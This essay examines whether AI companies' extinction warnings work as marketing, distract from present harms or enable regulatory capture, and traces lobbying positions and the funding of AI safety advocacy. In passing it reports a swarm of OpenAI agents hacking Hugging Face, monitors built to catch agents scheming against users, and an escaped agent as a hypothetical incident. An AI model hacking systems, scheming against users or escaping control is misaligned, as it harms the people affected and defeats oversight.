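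Extinction seems far away to most people who buy software, so the finding may carry over to AI, even though AI is not much like a cigarette. If it does, warnings could help to sell AI for a reason that neither Calo nor Serazio gives. Customers might choose Anthropic because a company that admits its product could be catastrophic sounds trustworthy about everything else. Some of its business customers may well reason this way, and the company would then be benefiting more from its candour than from fear.

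Researchers could test the hype version directly by giving managers the same facts about an AI model, adding the maker's warning for a random half of them, and asking everyone how capable they think the model is and whether they would pay for it. If Calo is right, the managers who saw the warning should think the model more capable and be more willing to buy it. If they think it more capable but are less willing to buy it, danger would still be a sign of power but a poor advertisement.

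## Has talk of extinction drawn attention from present harms or weakened regulation?

Researchers have run experiments on the distraction version of the marketing claim, which holds that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. The evidence on the capture version, which holds that companies use fear to get rules that suit them, comes from letters to governors, proposed amendments and campaign donations.

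### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

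| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

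The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could do immediate harm. One result, from Study 2, suggests distraction: people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

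This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who learns about extinction stops caring about deepfakes. But people can rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a legislative committee has limited time for hearings and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, on people who had already lived through a year of extinction stories. They can't show how years of such stories affect the priorities of editors, foundations and ministers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens in institutions.

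The experiments also suggest that people who want to stop AI development have little reason to belittle present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that want more public pressure on AI policy, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Most people avoid thinking about their own death and don't see how the story involves them. Messages about losing a job, or about what chatbots do to relationships and mental health, raise concern more.

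### Laws, grants and votes since 2023

By late 2023, talk of extinction risk had certainly reached the people who set agendas. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to critics of such talk, notes that the risk had come up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament. The critics included the editors of *Nature*, who argued in June 2023 that people should stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today.

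Laws and programmes that followed addressed present harms, which is evidence against the effect the editors described. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by software, called it quite comprehensive. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some present uses of AI and regulates its use in hiring and policing. In 2025 all fifty American states considered bills on AI, and 38 of them adopted about a hundred measures, most of them unrelated to extinction. Congress, which rarely passes laws about technology, made it a crime that year to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

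Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, after the spring's headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. It also renewed its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, with slightly more money over a shorter period. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

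The pattern in Google searches is similar. In data from 2022 and 2023, after adjustment for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright. Both effects were small, and most other topics showed no clear effect. The adjustment is crude because many other things influence what people search for.

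Some evidence fits the claim that talk of extinction has distracted from present harms. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already handling those subjects. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute in response to fears about the most powerful models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed its work to exclude some of the harms that critics care about most.

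ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk at once, which weakens all this evidence. Ford might have given more, and Congress might have passed a broader law, if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the opponents of the laws on present harms are known, and they seldom cited the risk of extinction. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed its provisions on bias and on dangerous models together. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, it cited competitiveness and simpler rules.

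The history of the AI Act also complicates Kayser-Bril's account. He says that von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted seconds later, and then helped to weaken the Act. In the dispute that nearly stopped the Act from passing that autumn, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general models. France and Germany had start-ups to protect. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause, campaigned for the binding rules. The people most worried about extinction were therefore pushing for a stricter law at the time when, on Kayser-Bril's account, von der Leyen used their worry to weaken it.

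Lennard found it suspicious that, in the autumn of 2026, chief executives warned of catastrophe just as opposition to data centres was growing. If they hoped to distract the public from data centres, they failed. Seven weeks later, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In South Carolina's Senate race, political groups backed by AI investors spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

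### The distraction argument in premises

Critics usually make the distraction charge in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, have written it out so that a reader can see what it needs. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment
   - it lets technology executives dominate the debate about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves
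   - it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks
   - it leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harms AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, but by playing down the risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophes. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

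The second premise is the weakest. More investment in AI doesn't by itself take attention from present harms, and it might pay for more research on bias. The premise holds only if attention is close to fixed and time spent on extinction comes out of time for present harms. That time could just as well come from unrelated topics, such as cryptocurrency. Some laws can also help with both extinction risk and present harms. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, or protecting employees who expose them, is useful whether the incident involves a discriminatory hiring tool or an escaped AI agent.

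A critic could still make a narrower claim, that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms where attention is scarce, such as at a two-day summit or in a small government institute. The Bletchley Park summit supports this claim. Bristow and colleagues record a related complaint from researchers of present harms, that companies punished some of them for raising problems but now at least profess concern about existential risk. Google pushed Gebru out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, though Google said she had resigned. But companies have also silenced people who worry about catastrophe. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts stopped staff from warning officials about safety. A company that wanted to use fear of the future as a distraction probably wouldn't stop its employees from voicing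 that fear.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen took his comparison from Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle's example, in a short 1983 article, was a milder law than Prohibition, a ban on shops selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists and the bootleggers never need to meet. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers, who could hardly argue for it in public, give them money.

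Yandle's idea is more useful than general suspicion of motives because it focuses on the details of a rule. In the 1970s American environmentalists wanted cleaner power stations. Burning low-sulphur coal from the western states was often the cheapest way to cut sulphur pollution. Congress instead passed a law that led regulators to demand expensive filters on every new coal plant, whatever coal it burned. Mining companies and unions in the east, where the coal is high in sulphur, had pressed for this because it removed the reason to buy western coal. The environmentalists' concern was real and the air did get cleaner, but their allies had chosen the most expensive way to clean it.

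An accusation of regulatory capture against AI companies therefore requires that some company want the same rule as the safety advocates, and that the rule take a form that helps that company more than safety requires. We can check the first condition against what companies said and did about actual bills.

### What the companies lobbied for

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI could go "quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license models above some level of capability. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Critics of regulatory capture cite this testimony most often, because an incumbent was asking for a licence that later entrants would need. Altman said at the same hearing that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

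OpenAI had taken a different position in Europe. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper, which *TIME* obtained the following June, objecting to a draft of the AI Act that might have treated all general-purpose systems as high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote. Legislators accepted some of its requests. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he retracted this within two days. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring companies to get official approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", although he had proposed roughly that requirement two years earlier.

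The fullest test was California's Senate Bill 1047, which in 2024 would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans, submit to audits and answer in court for catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm helped to sponsor it. OpenAI opposed it and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, kept calling for regulation but opposed it once there was a bill. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill by dropping a new state agency and the power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. It got much of what it wanted, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it applied only to the largest models.

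A milder bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after the governor rewrote it to resemble California's law.

Meanwhile, the industry asked Congress for federal pre-emption, which would stop states from passing such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

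| Measure | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI | Argued that general-purpose models are not high-risk in themselves |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed |
| | Meta | Refused to sign |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z | Opposed |
| | Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious approval |
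| | xAI | Elon Musk supported it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 (defeated) | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Lobbied for it, according to the *Financial Times* |
| | OpenAI | Had asked the White House for relief from state rules |
| | Anthropic | Opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Anthropic | Endorsed |
| | OpenAI | Asked that companies following federal or European rules count as complying |
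| | Meta | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (law) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Welcomed the final version and asked for a federal law |
| | a16z | Opposed |
| Federal law overriding the states, 2026 | a16z, OpenAI's president | Fund a campaign for it |
| | Anthropic | Funds a group that opposes it unless the federal standard is strong |

Most large companies fought most of the binding rules that safety advocates wanted. Andreessen expected chief executives to support regulation because it would give them a protected cartel, but in California they mostly sided with his own firm against such rules. OpenAI's record fits a simpler pattern, in which a company praises regulation in general and then works to soften each particular rule. That is bad for safety advocates, but it means OpenAI was resisting their rules, not using them against smaller rivals.

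Anthropic and Musk are the exceptions. Musk's support for SB 1047 is hard to interpret, because he had warned about AI for a decade but also ran a company that trailed OpenAI. Anthropic backed SB 53 while its largest competitors tried to avoid it, so it is the best candidate for a bootlegger.

### Two political networks

In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the group began with about $100 million and a plan to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation. It advocates light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it has raised $125 million so far from Andreessen's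 firm a16z, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

Public First Action formed a few months later to oppose it. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists its priorities, which include more openness from AI companies and export controls on AI chips. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July.

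Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation may be used to help elect anyone. The restriction probably makes little difference, since money that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Koltai found that Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs, which it could have done without using Anthropic's money. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's election spending.

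The largest contest between them was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Shortly before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign watchers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

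Neither network has tried very hard to persuade voters of its view of AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups ran similar advertisements, and many of those Koltai examined, from both networks, never mention AI. If companies thought that fear of extinction won elections for them, they would presumably have used it in these advertisements.

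OpenAI's position is especially awkward. In the autumn of 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, was one of six technology executives who signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump, promising to work with independent auditors. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, contrasts this with the millions that Leading the Future, a group Brockman funds, was spending to elect opponents of restrictions. Critics say that executives use danger to argue for regulating themselves, and this combination of warnings, a voluntary promise and spending against binding law is close to what they describe.

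*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center, treats both networks as one operation and reports that AI developers and investors gave such groups more than $180 million. Grouping the networks together obscures the fact that they want opposite things from Congress. But the watchdog is right that on both sides a few companies and their owners are paying to shape the rules that will govern them.

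### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks replied on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Sacks was a venture capitalist, but his accusation deserves a fuller argument than he could fit into a post.

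Such a case would begin with the cost of compliance, much of which is the same for a company of any size. Suppose, for illustration, that safety plans, audits and lawyers cost $2 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.004% of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 20%, and might close or sell itself to the larger company. This can happen even when the large companies never wanted the law. After Europe's privacy regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% but tended to keep the biggest ones. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated as a result.

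Anthropic would also pay less than a new rival to obey the laws it supports, because they require things it already does. It published its own safety policy in 2023, long before California required one. Such laws also reinforce its reputation for being careful, which is part of how it sells its products.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, strengthen the case. They compete with Anthropic's products and are often far cheaper. Their developers can't switch off a copy once somebody has downloaded it, or stop the new owner from removing its safeguards, so any law that makes developers answer for what happens to a model after release burdens them most. The same features that worry a safety advocate make these models a commercial threat to a company that keeps its own models closed. Controls on chip exports similarly hold back Chinese laboratories, which publish most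 of the best open-weight models. Anthropic said that one aim of the policies it was paying Public First Action to promote was to keep critical technology from America's adversaries. A sincere safety advocate and a company seeking commercial advantage would want the same rules here.

Amodei replied to Sacks a week later, pointing out that SB 53's main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. With that exemption, the start-up with $10 million in revenue in the invented example would pay nothing for the safety plan, and the smallest company required to write one would spend 0.4% of its revenue. The RAISE Act uses the same threshold. SB 1047 used a threshold based on training cost, which almost no small firm could have reached at the time, and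 Newsom gave the bill's narrow coverage as a reason for his veto.

Thresholds don't fully protect smaller firms. Legislators can lower them later, and a threshold based on computing power would cover more firms every year as chips improve. Start-ups that build on a large company's model may also face higher prices or stricter terms if the law applies to that company. These are reasons to watch the details of a law, and they apply much more strongly to the licence Altman proposed in 2023 than to a requirement to publish a safety plan.

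Sacks's argument was weaker when he blamed Anthropic for the state laws. Most of them deal with deepfakes, chatbots, hiring software and other present uses of AI, which legislators were worried about without Anthropic's prompting. Anthropic had also argued for less enforcement in SB 1047, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted regulation to crush its rivals. It may well gain something from the rules it supports, but the rules that passed are too mild to protect it from much competition. Export controls are the one policy it supports that could greatly benefit its business.

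A federal law could combine distraction from present harms with regulatory capture, a possibility that neither Sacks nor the critics on the left have emphasised. If Congress agreed that AI might cause a catastrophe and imposed modest duties on the largest developers, but in exchange cancelled the states' power to regulate AI, fear of extinction would have helped to remove state laws on deepfakes and discrimination. The industry would have the single set of rules it has wanted since 2025, and some safety advocates might accept the bargain. Congress has not passed such a law, and Public First Action opposes pre-emption unless the federal standard is strong. Yandle would tell people to watch how strong that standard would have to be.

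### Is the slowdown a cartel?

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. The plaintiffs say this amounted to a deal among rivals to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services.

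Companies that agree to hold back can all save the billions they would have spent racing one another, and the ones that are ahead stay ahead. Good intentions are a weak legal defence for such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an American engineering society's ban on members competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court answered that it could not excuse an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

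The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. Four executives can publicly share an opinion without having agreed to anything, and the analyst Gil Luria had noted that none of the companies had stopped training models. Amodei had also raised the legal problem himself and asked the government to mediate or to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which people forming a secret cartel would not usually do. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

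Even a lawful waiver could help the companies that receive it, because they would take part in setting the industry's safety standards and smaller developers might not. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety. So the suit accepts the danger and disputes who should be in charge of it. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Likewise, American law generally allows rivals to lobby together for a rule that would slow them all down, even if they expect to profit from it, but they may not simply agree among themselves to slow down.

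## Who pays for AI safety advocacy?

Marc Andreessen wrote that some people warn about AI because it is their job, and David Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" suggests that a whole industry employs them. Charitable funders gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025. AI companies themselves seem to have supplied at most about 2% of that, but about 80% came through funds whose main donors have owned shares in AI companies. Anthropic's founders and staff became very rich on paper in 2026, and their donations could make the field much more dependent on one company's success.

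### The largest donors

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Longterm Wiki, drawing on a LessWrong overview of the field, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at about $46 million in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

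Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays part-time evaluators to recommend grants. He was its only funder until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him. The fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main round that year, of which Tallinn is paying $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website for charitable grants and funds some AI safety work itself.

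The table uses Manifund's figures for 2025 and 2026 and adds figures for earlier years where they exist. Many of the figures are estimates, and money that one fund passes to another can appear twice. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund counts two whole grant programmes, while Coefficient counts only technical research, security and training.

| Funder ($ million) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
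|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 46 | 168 | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | under 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | – | – | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | 10 | 20 |
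| Four smaller funders | – | – | 7 | 33 |
| Total | – | – | 566 | 1,852 |

Much of this money pays for laboratory research, courses and salaries, and only some of it for public argument or lobbying. The field has grown quickly. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017.

Two cryptocurrency fortunes are missing from the table. In 2021 the promoters of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, sent half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, as a publicity stunt. He gave a large part of them to the Future of Life Institute, whose tax filing valued the gift at about $665 million. That is more than every funder in the table gave in 2025. The institute has mostly kept the money for its own work, and it granted only $7 million to others in 2025. Buterin's gift had no connection with the AI companies, so the institute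 could call for a pause in their work without depending on their donations.

The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity for longtermist causes, opened in February 2022. By September it had committed about $160 million to a range of causes, including AI. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and the fund never paid many of the grants it had promised. The bankruptcy administrators later asked a court to let them investigate $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, the charity that published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

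An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders of AI safety were there long before the boom, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from people new to the subject. A few exceptions have appeared since, such as the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million in September 2026. If talk of extinction were mainly a way to sell AI, we might instead expect the industry to have started paying for it once there was something to sell.

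### Money from companies and governments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. That year it set up an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, including Tallinn. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. One of them, at Apollo Research, is building monitors that try to catch AI agents scheming against their users. Manifund reports that the AI Safety Fund now appears to be winding down.

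Even if the Forum had paid out the whole fund in 2025, it would have supplied less than 2% of that year's total. That figure leaves out some company money that can't be counted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have all contributed to the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute has not published how much each gave. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing time, its own product, which it valued at $250 million over five years.

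Company money matters much more in politics. Anthropic has given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, the best-funded group lobbying for AI safeguards. That is up to two-fifths of the group's budget.

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify. It is a charity, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on what it calls AI resilience. That work includes making AI models safe, protecting young people and defending against engineered diseases. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for it, but by November it had not published a list of the grants. If the foundation gives the $250 million that Manifund expects, it will supply about 13% of the field's money in 2026, so the share that comes from AI companies that year depends heavily on whether the foundation counts as one.

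Government money goes mostly to research. Britain put £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency and the National Science Foundation offer universities grants of about $1.5 million each for research on understanding and controlling AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy can train people regulators may later hire.

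### How much of the money depends on AI shares?

Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, made his fortune at Google and also invested in Anthropic. The three funds that depend mainly on these donors gave $454 million in 2025, or 80% of the total in the table. A single research group can depend on all three funds. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters.

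The 80% figure makes the dependence look greater than it is, because most of these fortunes came from elsewhere. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. That was about a twentieth of Moskovitz's wealth at the time, if an estimate of roughly $10 billion is right. He made most of his money at Facebook, now Meta, which also builds AI models and has opposed most of the laws that safety advocates want. Any Meta shares he still owns would give him a reason not to pay for advocacy.

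The Anthropic stake has probably become much more valuable since then. If the $500 million reflected Anthropic's valuation of $183 billion in the autumn of 2025, and the non-profit has kept the shares, they would have been worth about $4 billion at the price investors paid in November 2026. New shares issued in the meantime would lower that figure somewhat. Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend this money on themselves, but the size of their future grants now depends partly on how well Anthropic does.

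Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that people can fairly criticise it. One argument for the policy is that AI shares work like insurance, because they pay the most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety research will most need money. But the shares also give the donor a financial interest in AI advancing quickly.

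Coefficient sometimes invests in companies that work on AI or biological safety. In October 2026 it adopted a rule that, by default, it and Good Ventures will donate those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient's reason is that the people who fund AI policy should not have a financial interest in companies the policy would affect. The foundation says Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

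### Which policies would a shareholder want?

Suppose a donor owns 1% of a leading AI company. The company's value is roughly the value of the AI market multiplied by the company's share of it. If investors value the market at $3 trillion and the company has 30% of it, the company is worth $900 billion and the donor's shares are worth $9 billion. A policy can change the size of the market, the company's share, or both. The numbers below are invented, but the effects go in the directions one would expect.

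| Policy | Value of the market | Company's share | Donor's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | $3 trillion | 30% | $9 billion |
| A costly licence that keeps out small rivals | $2.7 trillion | 40% | $10.8 billion |
| Export controls that hold back Chinese rivals | $3 trillion | 33% | $9.9 billion |
| A duty to publish safety plans | $3 trillion | 30% | $9 billion |
| Full liability for catastrophes | $2.7 trillion | 30% | $8.1 billion |
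| A speed limit on every company | $2 trillion | 35% | $7 billion |
| An indefinite ban on stronger models | $1 trillion | 30% | $3 billion |

The donor gains from a restrictive policy only if the company's share grows enough to make up for the smaller market. If a rule shrinks the market by a fifth, the company's share has to rise by a quarter for the donor to break even. A licence that only large companies can afford could plausibly raise the company's share enough. A ban that removes most of the market could not, unless the company had a very small share to begin with.

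Tallinn's published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits, liability laws, committees that could veto AI projects, and off-switches. Most of these would lower the value of his shares. His proposal to certify data centres might favour companies that can already afford the best ones. But a donor who mainly wanted to protect an investment in Anthropic would fund campaigns for licences and export controls rather than speed limits.

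A conflict of interest could show up less obviously, in what a donor declines to fund. Safety plans, tests of models and most alignment research cost a shareholder almost nothing, so a donor who owns shares can pay for them generously without having to choose between safety and money. Rejected proposals would be better evidence of whether shares influence donors, but they are difficult to study because funders publish only their grants.

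The OpenAI Foundation's position is more awkward because it funds its grants from its stake in OpenAI. In the invented example, a campaign that won an indefinite ban would eliminate two-thirds of the value of the foundation's stake and most of its future grants, including those for curing diseases.

### Anthropic's new fortunes

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, along with a Forbes estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* later estimated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion, based on a stake of about 1.8% per founder and a company valuation of $380 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's share sale in November, they would be worth about $150 billion if the founders' stakes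 had not changed.

In remarks quoted by NDTV, Dario Amodei said that employees had also pledged shares "worth billions at current prices" and that the company was matching their donations.

Most of this money may go to other causes, such as malaria nets. But if the founders gave away 5% of the $150 billion each year and put a tenth of that into AI safety, they would be giving the field $750 million a year, more than all the funders in the table gave in 2025. Added to the total expected for 2026, it would make up 29% of the field's money. People whose fortunes are almost entirely Anthropic shares would then be paying for a large part of the work of judging Anthropic.

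Nobody can force Anthropic's founders or staff to keep their promises to donate. David Callahan, who edits the magazine Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little in the early years because they are busy. He still expects the founders to follow through, because he thinks they are unlikely to leave $14 billion to each child.

Some of this money will probably pass through Coefficient, which advises other donors as well as spending Moskovitz's fortune. Coefficient and Anthropic have close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained from Trump's circle calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger rejected the suggestion that Coefficient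 is the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety laboratory funded by Coefficient, to help analyse what had happened. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. A sceptic could say that money from an early Anthropic investor was paying for an inspection of Anthropic's main rival, although OpenAI chose Redwood itself and presumably knew who funded it.

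### Who gets left out

Donors can influence a field without giving anyone orders. If they all think AI companies should become safer while they keep building, groups that agree will grow and groups that want to stop the companies will stay small. Karnofsky has argued for measures that let companies "do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". He may be right, but this opinion also suits his household's financial interests very well, because his wife owns Anthropic shares worth billions of dollars.

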